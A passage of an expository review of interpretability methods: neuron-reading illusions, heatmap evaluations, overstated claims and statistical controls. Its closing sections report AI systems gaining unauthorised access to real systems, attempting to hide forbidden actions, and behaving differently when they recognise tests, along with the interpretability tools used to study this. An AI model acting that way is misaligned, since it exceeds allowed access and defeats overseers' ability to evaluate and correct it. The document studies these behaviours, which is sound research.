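| Highest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chosen at random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random sentences. But a random direction, which mixes all 768 entries, produced patterns as often as a single neuron. Coherent top sentences for a neuron are therefore poor evidence that BERT uses that neuron for the concept they share. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

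Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible states, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic, and the topic changes with the dataset. A few unusual sentences also recurred often in the top-ten lists. The most distant 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of that dataset's top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

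The annotators contributed to it as well. Some reported about three times as many patterns per list as others. From the last row of the table, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Suppose a researcher looks at ten random sets and publishes the most convincing one. The chance that at least one of them seems to have a pattern is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 98\%$$

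The same arithmetic applies when a researcher picks heatmaps from many candidates. A reader who doesn't know how many candidates there were, or how the researcher chose among them, can't tell how surprising the printed heatmaps are.

Some neurons did behave consistently across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the count rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four. Their figures imply that only about 0.06% of pairs would have done so if a neuron's behaviour in one dataset had been unrelated to its behaviour in the others. Such a trend is hard to see in a list of the top ten sentences, because those sentences may have other things in common and the list leaves out the other four groups almost entirely.

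Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular token should behave similarly in any context. Its top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied collection of texts. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

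### Whether heatmaps help people

People who learn how a model works from a heatmap should be better at predicting what the model will do. In Yin and Neubig's test with GPT-2, heatmaps made participants' predictions only slightly more accurate. Participants saw a heatmap for the same choice they had to guess, so the highlighted words may have helped them guess that choice even if they learned nothing general about the model.

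In 2020, Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by never showing people an explanation of the case they had to predict. They tested five explanation methods on text and tables, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tables, and a method that compares an input with typical examples helped them predict how editing the input would affect the output. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, so ratings would have been a poor substitute for the test.

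Finding an unknown problem is a different task from predicting an output. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues built image classifiers that verifiably relied on an artefact, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also point to an artefact that the model did not rely on.

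The source tag was much easier to spot because it was plainly visible and had nothing to do with horses, so a heatmap that highlighted it looked wrong at once. A heatmap that highlighted a blurred field behind a horse would look normal, and readers are unlikely to investigate a map that looks normal, as happened with Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated attention maps.

### Labels as ground truth

Many papers score an attribution method by how well its output matches the words that people or language models have marked as important. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against such comparisons. Two papers from 2026 show why researchers still make them and what the scores measure.

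To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts, each combining part of a story with a science passage and a question about the science. In one example, the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and the answer in the passage is the leaves. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the answer and the words that supported it. To make the labels precise, the researchers kept only the words that both models had marked. The two models' annotations agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.91. Pramanik and colleagues call the annotations "human" in the paper's abstract and one of its tables, although language models made them.

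The agreement is good evidence that both models found the same supporting words in the passage, but it doesn't show that the model under study used them. Many language models can answer that photosynthesis takes place in leaves without the passage. If one of them did so, a faithful method would assign the passage little importance and would get a low score. Deleting the supporting sentence and checking whether the answer changes would identify these cases. The story is a more useful part of the design because it is unrelated to the question, so a method that rates it as important is probably wrong.

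The main measure subtracts the score on the story from the score on the science passage. According to the paper, the scores for each text add up to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so its result can't exceed 1. The published results for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must be on a different scale from the one the paper describes. HETA also did best in removal tests, but these used Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Huang and Chan showed favour methods with high average scores.

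Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews, hateful posts and fake news. Their attribution method ranks tokens by how strongly they contribute to recurring patterns in how a model's internal state changes from token to token. They used GPT-4.1's token rankings as the ground truth and report that their method matched them far better than Integrated Gradients or SHAP did.

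GPT-4.1 ranked up to 20 words in each text by their importance to the label, leaving out very common words. To check its rankings, two people ranked the words in 100 sentences from each dataset. The researchers compared the rankings with a measure that gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical lists. The two people's rankings scored 0.61 to 0.72 against each other, and GPT-4.1's scored 0.54 to 0.70 against theirs. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable and much cheaper substitute for a human annotator.

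Neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1 had any information about how the three models worked. The same ranking counted as correct for all three, even if they relied on different words. For a positive review that begins "great gift but expensive", GPT-4.1 chose "best", "great", "gift", "husband" and "gps". A model could well have lowered the review's score because of "but" and "expensive", and a method that correctly identified those words would have been marked down. The comparison measures plausibility, which is whether a method picks out words that a reader would connect with the label. Plausibility is useful in a tool that helps people find evidence in a text, but it does not establish faithfulness, which is whether the method picks out the words the model relied on.

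Researchers can also score, or train for, other qualities that make an explanation look trustworthy. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) combined six attribution methods for a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. They trained a second network to produce explanations that are stable, sparse and close to a weighted average of the six. Doctors have good reason to distrust explanations that change with the method, but stability doesn't show that an explanation is right. A map that highlighted the same few inputs for every patient would be perfectly stable whatever the model did. Agreement with the six methods isn't independent evidence either, because the network was trained to agree with them.

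### The return to reading neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that people had given up too early on interpreting neurons. These neurons are the hidden units inside a model's feedforward blocks, not the entries of the final state that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Many of these hidden units seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which was one reason researchers had turned to SAEs.

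In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most of this confusion came from poor tools and flaws in early models. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more had two related functions, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

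Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For instance, the weak activations of a neuron for the Titanic include other voyages and steam engines. Some texts that seemed unrelated to this neuron turned out to have "boat" as their next word, which his tool didn't show because it looked only at the preceding text. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He regards this as one job that expanded. That is convincing if someone watched the neuron change during training, but less so if a reader supplies the connection afterwards, because almost any two topics can be linked in a few steps.

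The technical companion to the essay relies less on judgement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and write descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because the description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded to American states in general, since random passages seldom mention any. High scores of this kind are also possible for models with random weights.

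Their simulation test is harder to pass. It uses the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token, then measures how much of the damage caused by switching off the neuron these predictions can repair. The predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This connects the description to the model's performance, which a list of examples can't do.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also give a reason to focus on strong activations. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's selected experts to zero, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that most weak activations, which may be hard to interpret, have little effect on how well the model predicts ordinary text.

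### What activates a neuron and what it contributes

A list of top examples shows what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) separates these two questions and points out that explanations of a neuron's effect on the output need their own tests. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. If later layers leave this unchanged, and we ignore the final rescaling, the effect on the logit of a token $t$ is

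$$a\,(w \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the token's vector in the output matrix. Suppose $w \cdot u_t$ is −0.5 for the token "John". An activation of −4 then raises the logit of "John" by 2, and an activation of +4 lowers it by 2.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so a list of its highest activations would leave out both prompts.

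*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already provided automatic descriptions of every neuron in this model, with a quality similar to a human expert's on automated measures. The description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. It could still be accurate, because it covers what activates the neuron rather than what the neuron contributes. The neuron activates on a mix of password cracking and the Bible, but its contribution has one simple function.

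*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why such cases cause disputes. Researchers say that a unit has a single meaning if it responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays a single causal role, and a unit can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The "John" neuron appears to have a single role without a coherent set of inputs. But the tool and the Gospel writer share only a name, so the example is better evidence that the neuron contributes a word than that it represents a meaning.

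In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a neuron that adds "John" may not be needed for the answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also put the readings to use. It selected neurons by both their activations and their contributions, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is useful evidence about the readings because the result does not depend on whether anyone finds them convincing.

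### How the texts affect the result

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. The post suggests testing the methods on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to check the descriptions on other texts but not evidence that they would fail. The BERT study gives a similar reason, although its neurons were of a different kind.

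inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, supplied some measurements. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons receive only tokens that the router has already sorted, and this alone could make them look tidy. In two such models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

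Goodfire's removal of weak activations also left a shared expert that processes every token untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. These counts don't show whether each neuron has a single function. But at one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels of the neurons the largest model needs for a single token, which limits what people can learn by reading neurons one at a time.

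## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

A sound experiment can still mislead readers if its results are overstated. Sometimes the claim contradicts the data, as when Abdelhalim and colleagues wrote that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones. More often, the numbers are right but the verb is too strong. For example, a researcher may train a probe to predict a property from a model's states, then write that the model "encodes" the property. Many readers take this to mean that the model uses it.

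### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They collected 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 about the internal workings of models, extracted 186 claims, and gave each claim two ratings on Pearl's ladder. The method rating is the highest rung that the experiment can support. Probes and attention maps are on rung 1, ablation and patching on rung 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness on rung 3. The wording rating depends on the language of the claim. "Predicts" is on rung 1, "mediates" on rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on rung 3. The gap is

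$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{wording rung} - \text{method rung})$$

A probe result reported with "encodes" has a gap of 2, and a patching result reported as "the circuit" has a gap of 1. One claim was purely conceptual and had no method to rate. For the other 185, the results were:

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

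Readers could take 53.5% of the claims to mean more than the method shows (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the wording. Papers that searched for circuits had the highest average rate, 64%. Applied papers had the lowest, 35%, probably because they tend to report how well a system performs, with little about what happens inside it.

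Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers and produced the main ratings under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the seven models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method ratings and 0.56 for both the wording ratings and the gap. The wording ratings fell below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance for the method and wording ratings.

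The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% when DeepSeek V3 rated them to 65.6% when Mistral Large did. Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9% of claims in the second procedure, nearly 12 points below its main figure. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it reflects only which papers were sampled. The average over the seven models is about 51%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary, but the exact percentage isn't very meaningful.

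The result also depends on which rung "encodes" belongs to. The rater instructions place it on rung 3, but the paper's closing checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a rung 1 claim. Under the checklist, a probing paper that used the word would have no gap. Joshi and colleagues recounted after accepting 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", and the rate fell to 47.0%.

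They also rated "may encode" the same as "encodes", because they wanted to measure what someone skimming an abstract could take away, whatever the researchers believed. They attribute the gaps mainly to the field's unsettled vocabulary and warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper in their calibration set made the strong claim of having fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, yet several groups had replicated its findings. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help a reader who acts on the stronger meaning.

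### Verbs and the evidence they need

Joshi and colleagues' word lists are mostly for claims about parts of a model, but the same approach works for claims about tokens and meaning:

| Wording | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "correlates with", "predicts" | Measurements of both things over a stated set of texts, compared with chance |
| "attends to" | Attention weights from named layers and heads |
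| "changes" | An edit to the token or state, its average effect on a named output, and a control edit of similar size |
| "relies on" | The same, over many ordinary texts and with more than one kind of replacement |
| "encodes", meaning "can be decoded from" | A probe that clearly beats the same probe on random labels and on an untrained model |
| "encodes", meaning "stores and uses" | The probe result, plus an intervention on the decoded information that changes the output as predicted |
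| "responds to the meaning of" | A response that survives paraphrase and is absent when the usual words appear without the meaning |
| "the mechanism for" | Tests of sufficiency and necessity, plus a search for other mechanisms that would do the same job |
| "understands" | Correct use of the idea across new wordings, tasks and situations, with controls for cue words at each step |

Saying that a model "relies on" a word requires more evidence than saying that its output "changes" when the word is edited, because a single kind of edit can change the output just by making the text strange. Saying that a model "does not rely on" a patient's sex is even harder to support, because deleting the word "female" from a hospital note usually leaves "she" and "her" in place, which still indicate the patient's sex.

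Joshi and colleagues' lists don't include "understands," and no fixed set of tests would settle whether a model understands something. A model might answer questions about drug doses correctly in any wording and then fail when the units change from milligrams to micrograms. Readers learn more from the names of the abilities that researchers tested than from the word "understands."

A sentence can also overreach in its scope when its verb is fine. Joshi and colleagues' checklist asks researchers to name the models, languages and tasks to which a finding applies, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, and the settings they varied. This matters especially for heatmaps, because a heatmap describes one text. To claim that a token matters to a model in general, they argue, researchers need an average over a stated collection of texts $p$, such as

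$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

and they need to check that the result doesn't depend on the choice of baseline or replacement.

### One sentence rewritten three times

Suppose researchers study a model that suggests diagnoses from hospital notes, and they write, "The model focuses on medically relevant terms." The sentence doesn't specify whether "focuses" refers to scores, effects or meaning, who decided which terms were relevant, or which notes the claim covers. The better wording depends on what the researchers did. The figures in the versions below are invented.

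If they looked at ten heatmaps, they could write:

> In ten test notes that we selected, most of the tokens with the highest gradient-times-input scores looked to us like medical terms. This observation is exploratory. We did not test whether these tokens affect the diagnosis.

If they ran a removal test with a random-token control, they could write:

> In 500 test notes, replacing every term on a preset medical list lowered the probability of the original diagnosis by 0.31 on average. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens lowered it by 0.06.

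This supports the claim that the diagnosis depends on the listed terms, at least for notes like these and this kind of replacement. The control would be weak if most of the random tokens were commas and words like "the", because replacing almost any noun would affect the diagnosis more. A stricter control would replace non-medical nouns about as rare as the medical terms. Even then, the test couldn't show that the model used the terms' meaning rather than just their spelling.

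If they combined an intervention inside the model with paraphrase tests, they could write:

> We copied the model's state at the end of a condition's name from one note into a note about a different condition. In 58% of 400 pairs, the model's diagnosis changed to the condition in the first note. The figure was 55% when the first note described the condition in everyday words, and 4% when that note mentioned the condition only to rule it out.

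The 55% result would show that the copied state still works when the wording changes, and the 4% result would show that the name alone is not enough. The researchers could then say that the state carries information about which condition the patient has, and that changing it can change the diagnosis. They still couldn't call it "the mechanism", because other routes may lead to the same diagnosis. They would also have to test notes from other hospitals before extending the claim to them.

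### How to report an inspection

Many findings will continue to come from people looking at examples, and a reader can weigh such a finding only if the report describes how they examined them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that researchers who inspect pictures can unintentionally pick flattering examples and can see what they already believe in ambiguous pictures. They advised being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture seems.

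They also recommended showing how an example compares with all the others. If a printed heatmap gives 80% of its score to medical terms, readers need to know whether the typical share across the test set is 75% or 20%. The report should describe how the researchers chose the examples and how many they viewed, including maps from methods and settings they abandoned.

A random sample allows a conclusion that hand-picked examples can't. Suppose researchers draw $n$ notes at random and the pattern appears in every one. If the pattern fails in a share $s$ of all notes, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

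$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a pattern appears in all ten of ten randomly chosen notes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 26%, so it could still fail in a quarter of all notes. With 100 notes, the limit is about 3%. Notes chosen because they showed the pattern can't be used to calculate a limit, because the calculation requires a random sample.

Even rare counterexamples are useful, because they can suggest a different explanation. For instance, if the heatmaps that fit the claim worst all come from notes with long lists of drug names, the model may be responding to the format of the notes.

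The report should also say who judged the examples and whether they knew what they were looking at. One way to blind the judges is to mix heatmaps from the trained model with heatmaps from a copy with random weights. A report of an inspection could then read as follows, again with invented figures:

> We drew 50 of the 2,000 test notes at random and made two heatmaps of each, one for the trained model and one for a copy with random weights. Two doctors, who did not know which was which, judged whether most of the ten highest-scoring tokens in each map were medical terms. Both said yes for 34 of the trained model's maps and 15 of the copy's. We print three of the 34 and three of the trained model's other 16, all drawn at random. We chose this method after viewing about 200 maps from two others, so we regard the result as exploratory.

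Researchers should call a finding "exploratory" when they found the pattern in the same data they use to support it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers use a similar label for some of their results. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, with a standing request that readers treat such results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting. The label does little good if it appears only in the body of a paper and the abstract states the finding as a fact.

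### Predictions, estimates and causes

Even when claims are carefully worded, researchers disagree about what kind of test an explanation should have to pass. Leavitt and Morcos argue that it should make a prediction that could turn out to be false, and they illustrate this by revising one hypothesis several times. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions, is too vague to refute because "foundation" has no clear meaning. A better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding them would not show that they matter. A still better version predicts that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy.

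The strongest version of a claim also includes a competing explanation. If the network relies on single neurons, switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective those neurons are. If the network relies more on patterns spread over many neurons, removing such a pattern should lower accuracy more than removing any one neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos cite a case that shows the difference these revisions make. In a well-known result, researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of reviews. Others later switched it off and found little effect on the network's ability to recognise sentiment, perhaps because other neurons acted as backups. The researchers had been right to predict that such a neuron existed, but the prediction that the network needed it failed.

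Interventions have since brought the field closer to this standard, and they expose wrong guesses, as when Khan and colleagues' predictions about Laya failed. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that current causal work still falls short of what researchers need to find and fix faults in a model. A claim about a fault would need a stable unit to intervene on, effects that researchers can predict, and clear criteria for success and failure.

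*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the large number of points measured, found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. Someone who tests 200 unrelated directions in a language model at the usual 5% level should expect about ten to look significant by chance.

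The paper reproduces the effect with 300 film-review sentences and a version of BERT with random weights. Several components of the model's internal states correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe also did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations. Results that are well above chance, but no better than the same method achieves on a random network, are harder to deal with.

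To catch these, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on alternatives to the trained model. A copy with random weights tests whether the result depends on training, and a copy with only one block of layers reset tests whether it depends on that block. If $T$ is the result for the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the results for $B$ random copies, a simple test is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

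With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For the hospital model, $T$ could be the share of the attribution that falls on medical terms. If the trained model's share were 40% and the 20 copies ranged from 30% to 38%, the result would be significant, but most of the 40% would not be due to training. The paper therefore also calls for effect sizes and margins of error.

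It measures the quality of an explanation $e$ by how well it predicts the model's answers to questions $q$ drawn from a stated set:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the size of the error. One question might be "How much does the probability of this diagnosis change if token $i$ is replaced?" The explanation "only the listed terms matter" predicts no change for any other token, and $L$ measures how wrong its predictions are on average. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the data don't favor either one, and the paper recommends reporting both. It exempts exploratory work from these rules because that work is meant to produce hypotheses.

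Joshi and colleagues share the concern about rival explanations but start from causes. They want researchers to state the exact quantity a claim is about, the changes that would reveal it, and the explanations that would still fit the evidence. In the hospital model's case, medical terms tend to be rare words, so a model that responded to any rare word would produce much the same heatmaps and removal scores as one that responded to medical content. More notes of the same kind wouldn't separate the two explanations. The researchers would need different texts, such as ones with common medical words like "cough" and rare words with no medical meaning. Joshi and colleagues' own example is a feature for honesty that might equally be a feature for formality if the honest texts in the sample are also the formal ones.

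### Usefulness as the test

Other researchers would judge an explanation mainly by what people can do with it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. They now prefer to choose a real problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first.

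Nanda and colleagues made the change partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs could reproduce a model's states, but concluded that they had learned far more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

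Nanda and colleagues' main example of success concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8%. This result was useful even though it didn't prove that the direction was the only or the true representation of being tested. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could in principle also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and that subtracting these would have caused some of the 8%. They don't think this happened, but the possibility is a reason to report what the subtraction did and to be careful about claiming what the direction "represents".

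Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real problem. They set the same requirement for any other claim. They point to evidence that SAE-based classifiers fail on unfamiliar data, and argue that the training data had not determined which features would carry over. They think researchers could have predicted the failure by asking in advance whether it had.

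Nanda and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They warn that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal, as when a lie detector catches only open admissions of lying. They advise researchers to keep looking for such failures, test on different data and replace the proxy when necessary. They also count a successful prediction as a proxy task, so their approach overlaps with Leavitt and Morcos's. They were themselves disappointed with SAE classifiers after testing them on a task, without using a theory of identifiability.

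The guarantees that Joshi and colleagues want are also hard to obtain, because they depend on assumptions about the data that researchers may be unable to check for a large language model. Joshi and colleagues note that proving a feature is uniquely recoverable doesn't establish that the model uses it.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. If the claim is that a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests in a given collection, a good test on that collection is enough. The objection to relying on such a test becomes serious when someone expects the classifier to work on a new kind of request, or says that it detects the model's intention to cause harm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatic view but adds that a practical benchmark also needs a comparison with random alternatives and a margin of error, because a benchmark, like any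 other test, can produce a spurious success.

### Public claims about what a model was "thinking"

These choices of wording now affect how companies explain AI incidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term research agenda towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude models, had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", and he sees a growing need to explain the causes to the public.

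Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of the incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests because a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic later reported that it had first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. This is good reporting of an inspection because readers can see how many transcripts the company searched, how it searched them, and what the method missed.

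Transcripts are strong evidence of what a model did and weaker evidence of why. Lindsey expects them to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Explanations of a model's behaviour will then depend more on its internal states, which the public can't read.

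In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding. It does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped them find cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". They presented these as case studies and checked them with independent methods.

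Saying that a model "believed" it was being tested needs about as much evidence as saying that it "understands" something. A description might mention a test because the prompt contains words typical of tests, even if the model's actions didn't depend on those words. An investigator could instead report, for example, that the descriptions mentioned testing in 30 of 100 replays of the incident and in 2 of 100 similar tasks outside tests, that rewording the prompt made little difference, and that suppressing the corresponding state changed how often the model took the unauthorised action. Readers could then decide whether to call that a belief, and another team could check each figure.
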